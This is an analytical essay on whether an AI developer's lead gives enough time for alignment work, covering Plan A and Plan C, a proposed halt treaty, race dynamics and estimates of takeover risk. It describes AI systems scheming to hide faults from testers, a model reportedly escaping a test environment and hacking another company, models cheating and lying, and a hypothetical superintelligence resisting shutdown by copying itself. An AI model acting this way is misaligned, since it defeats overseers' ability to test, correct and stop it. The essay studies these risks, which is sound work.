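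For a company that doubts AI can ever be trustworthy enough for a handoff, the roadmap discusses improving human minds instead. The most promising method is to copy human brains into software so that people can think as fast as AI. This might take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, so it is almost hopeless with a lead of 12 months or less.

### What the authors expect

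Greenblatt and Larsen say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of their plan, because a few months provide too little time and too few resources for anything better. Greenblatt would much rather buy more time than hand over in a rush. Hamamoto quotes *AI 2040*, which calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". Plan D is a race at nearly full speed.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, estimated how each plan would turn out if developers attempted it from early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact figures. Takeoff here means the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

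| Path | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |
| The leading company slows down by at least a month | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation slows companies down by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 45% |

Slowing down under Plan C makes takeoff only about five weeks longer than in a race, yet Lifland thinks it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. If he is right, even a short delay helps a lot. Some of the improvement probably comes from the fact that a company that would choose to slow down would also be more careful in other ways. But a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster is far from enough to show that a few months suffice.

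Kokotajlo and Larsen disagree sharply with their co-author Greenblatt about Plan C. They put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 70 percent, and he puts it at about 20 percent. For a race, Kokotajlo's estimate is 90 percent and Greenblatt's is 45 percent. The estimates for the two plans may rest on slightly different assumptions, but both men seem to think that spending the lead on safety would reduce the risk by 20 to 25 percentage points. They disagree far more about how dangerous AI is to begin with. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view could reasonably say that a few months would probably suffice, though that would still leave about a one-in-five chance of takeover.

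Greenblatt is also more willing than many people to hand over control to AI systems without proof of safety. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he says it may well be right to do so while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse.

*AI 2040* doesn't expect companies to follow even this plan, giving Plan C a 10 to 20 percent chance and a race 25 to 50 percent. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will build systems well past the point where they should have paused, while people hold on to decisions they no longer understand. Control would then pass to AI because people had become too slow to follow events, and the company would never have checked whether its systems were ready.

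## The case that no lead won by racing is long enough

*AI 2040* treats Plan C, in which a company uses whatever lead it has for safety work, as a fallback. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer an agreement because they expect safety work to take longer than any lead a developer could win by racing. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so a US government determined to stay ahead could slow its companies by only a few months. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks alignment could take decades and wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI.

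### Why a few months are too short

Kokotajlo gave his reasons to 80,000 Hours in July 2026. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, seeing what fails and fixing it. He doubts this will work for the most dangerous faults in AI, because a scheming system could hide them until people could no longer stop it. Researchers therefore couldn't count on quick feedback about whether a fix had worked.

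Delays would also add up. Kokotajlo thinks the basic design of AI could change several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each design. Developers would probably have to halt and reassess more than once, and they might have to restart some runs. If a run takes three months, repeating four of them would take a year.

The safety tax could cause another long delay. Kokotajlo imagines an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much computing power. If the supply of computing power grew tenfold in a year or two, developers could wait that long and then use the method. A developer with a six-month lead would fall behind before then, unless a common rule made its rivals wait too.

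Kokotajlo says he is unsure how long all this would take. If humans did all the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He finds a few years plausible with a billion aligned AI researchers as good as human experts and thinking 100 times as fast, but developers would first have to align those researchers. Both he and Aschenbrenner want years for the work and doubt that months would be enough. But Kokotajlo doesn't want anyone to have a two-year lead during takeoff, because whoever controlled superintelligence that far ahead of everyone else could dominate them.

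### How Plan A would replace a lead with shared time

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need.

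The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on controlling the specialised chips used to train and run AI. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and the United States and China have power over all of them. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would find most existing chips in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

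Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could start without the hardware by sending people to check that the chips were switched off. But switching off the chips would also cut off customers, and new data centres with monitoring might take six to 18 months to set up.

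Data centres used to answer customers' questions would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Work done in research data centres would be public, including how companies trained their models. Governments could then see whether a company was breaking the rules, and outside scientists could look for the causes of models' bad behaviour. Companies in other countries could also copy the methods and catch up.

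A leader would normally try to prevent that, but Plan A encourages it. When AI is rapidly improving itself, a developer six months behind may face a rival with vastly more capable systems. Kokotajlo argues that at a slower pace, a six-month gap is not a big deal. The agreement therefore makes a lead less valuable, so developers have less reason to hurry to gain or protect one.

Both countries would cap AI capability at the same level and raise the cap at the same rate. Companies would have to make *safety cases*, evidence-backed arguments that their systems are safe enough to build and use. Each government would regulate its own companies and pressure the other if it disliked what it saw. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project tells a critic at Google DeepMind that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices and let companies work out alignment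 for themselves.

At first, the safety cases would rest mainly on keeping AI systems contained. Companies would run them in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so in the mid-2030s both countries would pause at AI about as capable as top human experts and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If they didn't solve it, they could extend the pause, whereas a developer relying on a lead would have only until its rivals caught up.

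### Why MIRI wants a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

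Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but let other countries continue, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is roughly the lead Aschenbrenner wanted, but Scher and colleagues don't think it would be enough.

They think alignment research is at too early a stage. A model's training determines hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers still can't reliably stop models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, which should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Before lifting the halt, they might require alignment researchers to solve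 such problems for years and to agree on which methods work. A two-year lead would barely give researchers time to build such a record.

In December 2020, Soares judged that a research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. One small institute's failure is weak evidence about what thousands of researchers could do, but it shows that three years of work can end without a solution.

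MIRI also doesn't expect AI to do the work safely. Human-level AI may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and AI that could solve it may be too dangerous to build. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares predicts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He also doubts that people would listen if the right answer were to back off.

MIRI would therefore stop development before AI can automate AI research, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen would pause late to get more help from AI. Scher and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, doubt that anyone can tell in advance which system will be dangerous. If developers paused too late, governments would have to control who could run the dangerous system as well as who could train new ones.

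The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded about fourfold. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. It also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat these limits. Researchers have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would need only 10²² after:

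log(10²⁴ / 10²²) / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Anyone could then train it without approval.

| | Plan A | The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Rises to top human experts, then stays there until alignment is solved | Stops before AI can automate AI research |
| Likely length | About ten years | Potentially decades |
| Advanced AI research | Mostly open to the public | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |

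In *A short summary of AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they would prefer a shutdown to Plan A if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would either add little to safety or be too dangerous. They would prefer Plan A if the agreement is likely to fail and building more capable AI early is both safe and useful. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order a shutdown.

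### Whether governments would agree

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt doesn't exist.

China and the United States may want incompatible things. Astral Codex Ten suggests China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. But Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout, so the result would not be a tie. Several critics whom Mowshowitz discusses think China would accept equality but not American superiority. Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, though he thinks both would have much to gain.

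He also argues that a crisis can quickly change what governments will do, as Covid did when they ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions of dollars. There are early signs of movement on AI. Kokotajlo says that in the weeks after *AI 2040* appeared, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. The petition and endorsements show some support for giving governments this power, but they don't show that either government would use it.

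Even if both governments signed, they would have to decide which systems to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal, because the plan explains how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo expects them to argue, bargain and threaten, one case at a time. He also thinks the plan's most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, so the missing procedure is a serious weakness. A halt would be simpler to apply, since regulators wouldn't have to judge one increasingly capable system after another.

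Other critics think Plan A would do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. The writer Ramez Naam calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism" and doubts that AI will improve as abruptly as the plan assumes. Mowshowitz replies that the restrictions are milder than many that free countries already accept, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

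### What would happen if the agreement collapsed

Plan A lets the world's supply of AI chips keep growing, so if the agreement failed, developers would start racing again with far more computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much would make it ten times as fast. This is roughly a square-root rule:

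speed-up ≈ √(growth in computing power)

With 100 times the computing power, a 12-month takeoff would last about five weeks. If rivals sped up equally, a six-month lead would shrink to less than three weeks.

Plan A addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could have switches that disable the other's data centres. Or the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. If the agreement failed, both countries would be left with roughly the chips they had when it began. Kokotajlo points out that they would also keep what they had learnt about alignment, but they would keep any better training methods too.

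One contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would rather restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow progress in algorithms. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If the agreement then failed, developers would need time to build new data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo is sympathetic, but he thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break safety methods than larger versions of current AI are.

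History gives little reason to expect an agreement to last for decades. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This is a bigger problem for MIRI's halt than for Plan A, which needs an agreement to last only about ten years.

A pause can also end before alignment research has made much progress. The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that begin with the United States and China interested in something like Plan A. On average, these have gone much better than its games without such a deal. But in roughly two of them, players cut computing power so sharply that alignment research made little progress, and then a new US administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. A handful of games run by the plan's supporters can't show how likely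 this outcome is.

### Cheaper methods and hidden projects

Both proposals depend on advanced AI needing huge numbers of chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will publish a method that works on modest hardware, after which nobody could control who used it. The reader would restrict the spread of AI research, which is almost the opposite of Plan A's openness. Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to them if there is enough political support. Another commenter points out that if only the American and Chinese governments could see such a method, either could use it secretly.

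A hidden project could also use chips that inspectors missed. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would move at about an eighth of full speed, so a takeoff that takes one year at full speed would take about eight. The AI Futures Project's calculation gives more than a decade. Either figure leaves time to find the project, but the project could also learn from the research that Plan A makes public.

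Kokotajlo thinks Plan A handles a hidden project better than a halt would, because the open projects keep advancing and can stay ahead of it. If they stopped completely, a large hidden project would eventually overtake them. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find violators, then sanction them and, if that failed, take stronger action to disrupt them. They concede that a country openly breaking the treaty might build superintelligence before others could stop it, because their draft lets existing chips remain in use.

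### What a leader should do now

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. The United States would lose a little of its lead, though Chinese developers who copy American work would slow down too. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already made some of the sacrifices itself. He suggests starting with a rule that companies use no more than about 20 percent of their computing power for research and development and keep the rest for customers. He also wants companies to start building the monitoring devices that an agreement would need.

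MIRI's position implies that a leader should use its influence to get everyone to stop, since stopping alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would have to give up its technological lead. They suggest starting with transparency and other measures that build trust, since governments aren't ready for a full halt. They think AI company leaders who fear a catastrophe but keep racing face a collective action problem that only joint action by all the relevant companies and governments can solve.

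## The case against seeking a lead

Aschenbrenner wants a developer to win a long lead, and Greenblatt and Larsen want it to use a short one well. Some critics think seeking a lead at all is a mistake, because rivals will respond by speeding up until the lead is gone. Others think safety depends less on lead time than on what developers learn by releasing systems and how well society copes when AI fails.

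### How seeking a lead can start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They worry that developers will cut corners on safety and that conflict will become more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adds that belief in a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, even if no race exists.

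The process begins when influential people in the leading country announce that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner did so in 2024. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at intellectual work.

Rival governments also hear the argument for seeking a lead. A government that had seen AI mainly as a way to raise productivity must now consider that it may end up at another country's mercy. In response, it may spend far more on AI or try to steal the leader's work. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination seriously.

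As the rival speeds up, the lead shrinks, leaving less time for safety. Officials in the leading country take the rival's effort as proof that they were right about the race. Kannegieter warns that leaders who think the contest is existential and nearly over could justify almost anything to win it. Growing hostility may also make the rival less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a formal model in which a state that is behind is more willing to use a risky technology when the two sides are highly adversarial.

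An example shows how much the rival's response matters. Suppose the leader is 30 months from takeoff at its present speed, its rival is six months behind, and the leader then speeds up by a quarter.

| | Months until the leader reaches takeoff | Months until the rival reaches takeoff | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 24 | 36 | 12 |
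| Both speed up by a quarter | 24 | 28.8 | 4.8 |

If the rival doesn't react, the leader doubles its lead, but the rival still arrives in 36 months. The leader has only moved six months from before takeoff to after it begins, which could still help if Greenblatt and Larsen are right that late months are worth more. If the rival speeds up by a fifth, the lead is six months again and takeoff comes six months earlier, so the leader gains nothing. If the rival matches the leader's speedup, the lead falls below five months and the rival arrives seven months sooner.

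A leader can slow its rival down, for example by restricting the rival's supply of chips, but the rival is likely to see that as hostile too.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if AI improved gradually, rivals would see the advantage coming and either keep pace or intervene. The advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it.

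A large lead could also provoke an attack, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but the huge data centres and power supplies would be very hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race. The race would then have to be so close that the time for safety work, the usual reason for wanting a lead, would be "completely absent".

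The risk of war may be smaller than this suggests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They point out that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

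However, a government that dismisses superintelligence also has little reason to race to build it. Aschenbrenner's plan works best if American officials believe superintelligence would be decisive and Chinese officials don't, but he has to persuade the Americans in public. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was a difficult trade-off and that he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read his essays. But Chinese leaders don't need to read them if they can see the US government acting on them.

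Some people accept all this and still think a race is inevitable. They treat it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

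value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). With these payoffs, even fairly unreliable inspections could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

But the result depends heavily on how much winning alone is worth. If it is worth 9 instead of 2, each country needs to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it is worth more than 10, racing is always the better choice. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that rushing can be the losing move because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She thought the choice depended partly on how much safety a slower pace would gain and how bad it would be to come second. A leader who expects AI to be easy to control will put a high value on winning alone, so people disagree about racing largely because they disagree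 about how dangerous AI is.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government does race. The government estimates a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds superintelligence. It would hold back only if it could lower its estimate for China to below 10 percent.

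### Whether rivals would race anyway

The most common reply to these critics is that rivals will race whatever the leader says, so restraint would only give up the lead. This is largely true of companies, which compete for customers and investment whether or not they have a theory about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race is among companies based mainly in the United States. A company founded out of concern for safety can still add to that race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which then became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

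The evidence about China is mixed. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing a race began with that plan. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy.

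China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which an article in Transformer describes as necessary for a serious state effort. The article's author has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on this subject, so their conclusions are not independent. Rendall and colleagues, who rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, similarly say that China does not appear to be racing but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

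China's restraint may also come from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. It is therefore hard to tell from China's behavior whether it has chosen not to race or lacks the means to.

Better evidence would come from what China does when its circumstances change. The United States has loosened some of its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese developers used the larger supply mainly to serve customers, that would suggest they were not racing, but if the government gathered the chips into a few enormous training projects, it probably would have raced anyway. A second test is when China's effort grows. The critics would have a strong case if it grew after American declarations and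 Chinese officials cited them as the reason, and a weak one if it grew after technical breakthroughs, regardless of what American politicians were saying. A third test is whether China slows down when the United States offers to do the same.

The effects of talking about an AI race are easier to see inside the United States. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation, and quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China. Companies have used the same language to ask for money. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI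 Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

Race talk may weaken caution in China as well. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but this step in the argument has the least evidence available.

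### Learning by gradual release

The other argument against seeking a lead is that safety does not come mainly from extra time before a deadline. Many developers practise *iterative deployment*, in which they release each model widely, fix what goes wrong and then release a better one. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, defends the practice in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but he objects to reserving the best models for governments and AI companies.

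Barak argues that millions of users and independent experts can notice failures that would go unseen in a closed setting. Closed settings are also the most dangerous, because AI is used there to train its successors or work on national security. If a company trusts a model enough for those jobs, he says, it should be able to make the model safe enough for the public. His employer makes money from releasing models, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

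He also thinks secrecy could start a race. In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack and the US government stops companies from releasing new models. Rumours spread about what the hidden models can do. China stops publishing its own models and starts a secret programme. Eventually, one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. A developer that stopped disclosing its progress so it could use its lead for safety work could cause similar suspicion.

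Gradual release works only if faults appear while people can still fix them. Barak thinks they mostly do, because current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". A model may misread an instruction, cheat on a task or break a rule to finish it, but its failures relate to the task, and it doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use AI to monitor AI, and add more monitors to catch more failures. Extra monitors would be useless if the models were all working together towards a hidden goal.

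He points out that models can already carry out long plans. One refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. Still, he admits that scheming could appear in more capable models and that testing for it will become harder. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as AI helps build its successors. He is optimistic that developers can shrink it through careful work and investment, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

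### Making society harder to damage

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people on both sides of the debate pay too much attention to the pace of AI development. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone reforms the trials. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

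They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one careful developer with a long lead would not protect the public from everyone else's AI. They call for many kinds of defence besides alignment, and say that *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected. Barak gives examples. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and governments could detect new viruses earlier and stockpile better protective equipment. Hospitals and city halls that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install software updates and watch for intruders.

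Most of this work doesn't use up a developer's lead, because other people can do it while AI development continues. It does take time, though, and the time available depends on how quickly a dangerous ability spreads from the best models to those that attackers can use. Barak sees restrictions on what models will tell people about biological weapons as a way to gain time to build other defences. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

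### What each side assumes about takeoff

The main reply to both views is that some failures can't be corrected afterwards. Rendall and colleagues argue that a misaligned superintelligence would have strong reasons to prevent people from switching it off. It could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running. People could stop it only before it became that capable. They also warn that early success with alignment could make people complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made governments assume that deterrence will always work. Kokotajlo's objection to trial and error, that a scheming system could hide its faults, also applies.

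Recent events give each side some support. Rendall and colleagues cite an OpenAI model's hacking of Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training or testing. By Barak's definition, that failure was probably bounded, and investigators could study it afterwards. But it happened during testing, so gradual release could not have prevented it.

Gradual release requires each generation of AI to last long enough for people to find its faults. Suppose a serious fault takes three months to appear. If a new generation comes once a year, developers have nine months left to fix the fault before the next one arrives. If progress is ten times as fast, a new generation comes about every five weeks, and two more will have arrived, possibly with the same fault, before anyone notices it. Developers can therefore learn from releases only if takeoff is slow or someone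 slows it down.

The resilience view can hold even if AI improves rapidly, provided that its effects on the world remain slow. Hospitals, courts and factories may take years to adopt a new system. But AI research takes place inside companies that are already handing much of the work to AI, and it faces fewer obstacles to adoption. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI still struggles with open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. These results are evidence against an immediate takeoff, but Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving and plan to repeat the tests regularly. Even if the economy adopts AI slowly, a superintelligence that could break into computer systems or manipulate people might do great harm before most organisations had adopted it.

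People who want a lead for safety have to assume that takeoff is fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter, but slow enough for a pause to keep people in control. If AI improves gradually over a decade, there is time for faults to appear and for society to adapt. A six-month lead then matters little, as Kokotajlo says of Plan A. If takeoff lasts a year or less, neither gradual release nor social reform can keep up by itself, and developers need some way to stop and check their systems.

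## How long the safety work takes

Nobody knows how long developers would have to pause to do the safety work, because nobody has yet aligned an AI system much smarter than people. Estimates run from a few months to several decades. Some come from comparisons with other kinds of engineering, some are deadlines that developers set themselves, and others are forecasters' judgements about how dangerous AI is. The time needed depends on how much of the work AI can do.

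### What ordinary engineering suggests

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, proposed a minimum. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of success. He expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes *T* months:

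minimum extra time = the smaller of *T*/2 and 24 months

If the reckless project takes 18 months, the careful one needs at least nine months more. A two-month lead covers the minimum extra time only if the reckless project would finish within four months. A two-year lead always covers it, but a project that barely met Yudkowsky's standard of care would still fail almost three-quarters of the time.

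Yudkowsky drew the figure from other fields where mistakes are expensive or deadly. Engineers test a space probe far more thoroughly than most machines because they can't repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost error-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work much faster if their patients were plants and killing one in ten were acceptable. He also recalled an experiment in which students gave much the same forecasts for an average case as for the best case, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

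These examples make it likely that safety adds time, but they are little help in estimating how much. The NASA example measures money, not time, and Yudkowsky offered 50 percent as a reasonable working assumption, without data from AI projects. He also pictured programmers doing the work, whereas under current plans AI would do much of it.

He and Soares have since said that a careful developer should hope for more than a year of lead. They expect the first developers of AGI to find faults that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, from July 2017, lists what those faults might be. In its scenario, a company could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored the consequences. The staff want an alarm that goes off when the system has a dangerous thought, but they can't read its thoughts.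 Or they discover that it has the wrong goal, and giving it a new one would take huge amounts of training data that don't exist. Retraining a tangled system so that people can inspect its parts takes many months.

The list's author warns that these examples are a narrow sample, and thinks the more likely problem is that developers will see that a system is hostile and have no idea how to change it. The list shows why a delay could be long but gives no probabilities. One of the listed problems has become easier, at least for now, because current models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

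### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set the best-known deadline for alignment. It announced a new team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To test their methods, they would train misaligned models and see whether they could detect the worst kinds of misalignment. Success meant convincing other AI and safety researchers that they had solved the problem.

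The announcement gave reasons for optimism, such as promising early experiments and better ways to measure progress, but it didn't explain why the work should take four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030. The four-year target may therefore be better evidence of when the company needed an answer than of how long finding one would take.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company had promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on the problem over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 percent,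 so it could have meant equal amounts each year or almost nothing until the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who led the company, said publicly that it would concentrate on rigorous testing and learn from experience.

The team's end is weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough, because about 25 people worked for less than one year with a fraction of the promised computing power. It does show that an estimate in years is of little use unless the developer also provides the people and computers that the estimate assumes. A developer with a two-year lead and a small safety team might achieve less than one that puts most of its resources into safety for six months.

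### How much risk months and years would remove

Other forecasters start with an amount of time and estimate how much risk would remain. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows ten years for safety work under an international agreement, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent with the international agreement and 75 percent if developers make almost no safety effort.

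Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A, according to an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Together with the two men's estimates for a race and for Plan C, this figure shows that they disagree about which months matter most.

| | Race at nearly full speed | A few months for safety | About ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 45% | 20% | 7% |
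| Kokotajlo | 90% | 70% | 15% |

By Greenblatt's estimates, the first few months remove 25 percentage points of risk and the remaining years only 13 more. By Kokotajlo's, the first few months remove 20 points and the remaining years another 55. The comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo's last figure covers more than an AI takeover, and because a world that agreed to wait ten years would probably be more careful in other ways. But it suggests that people who expect about the same benefit from a short pause can disagree about whether it would be enough.

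Neither man has measured how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo gives several reasons for expecting it to take more than a year, but he also appeals to ordinary experience. He says that most things take more than three months and that people have never before had to make a mind that is smarter than they are and shares their values.

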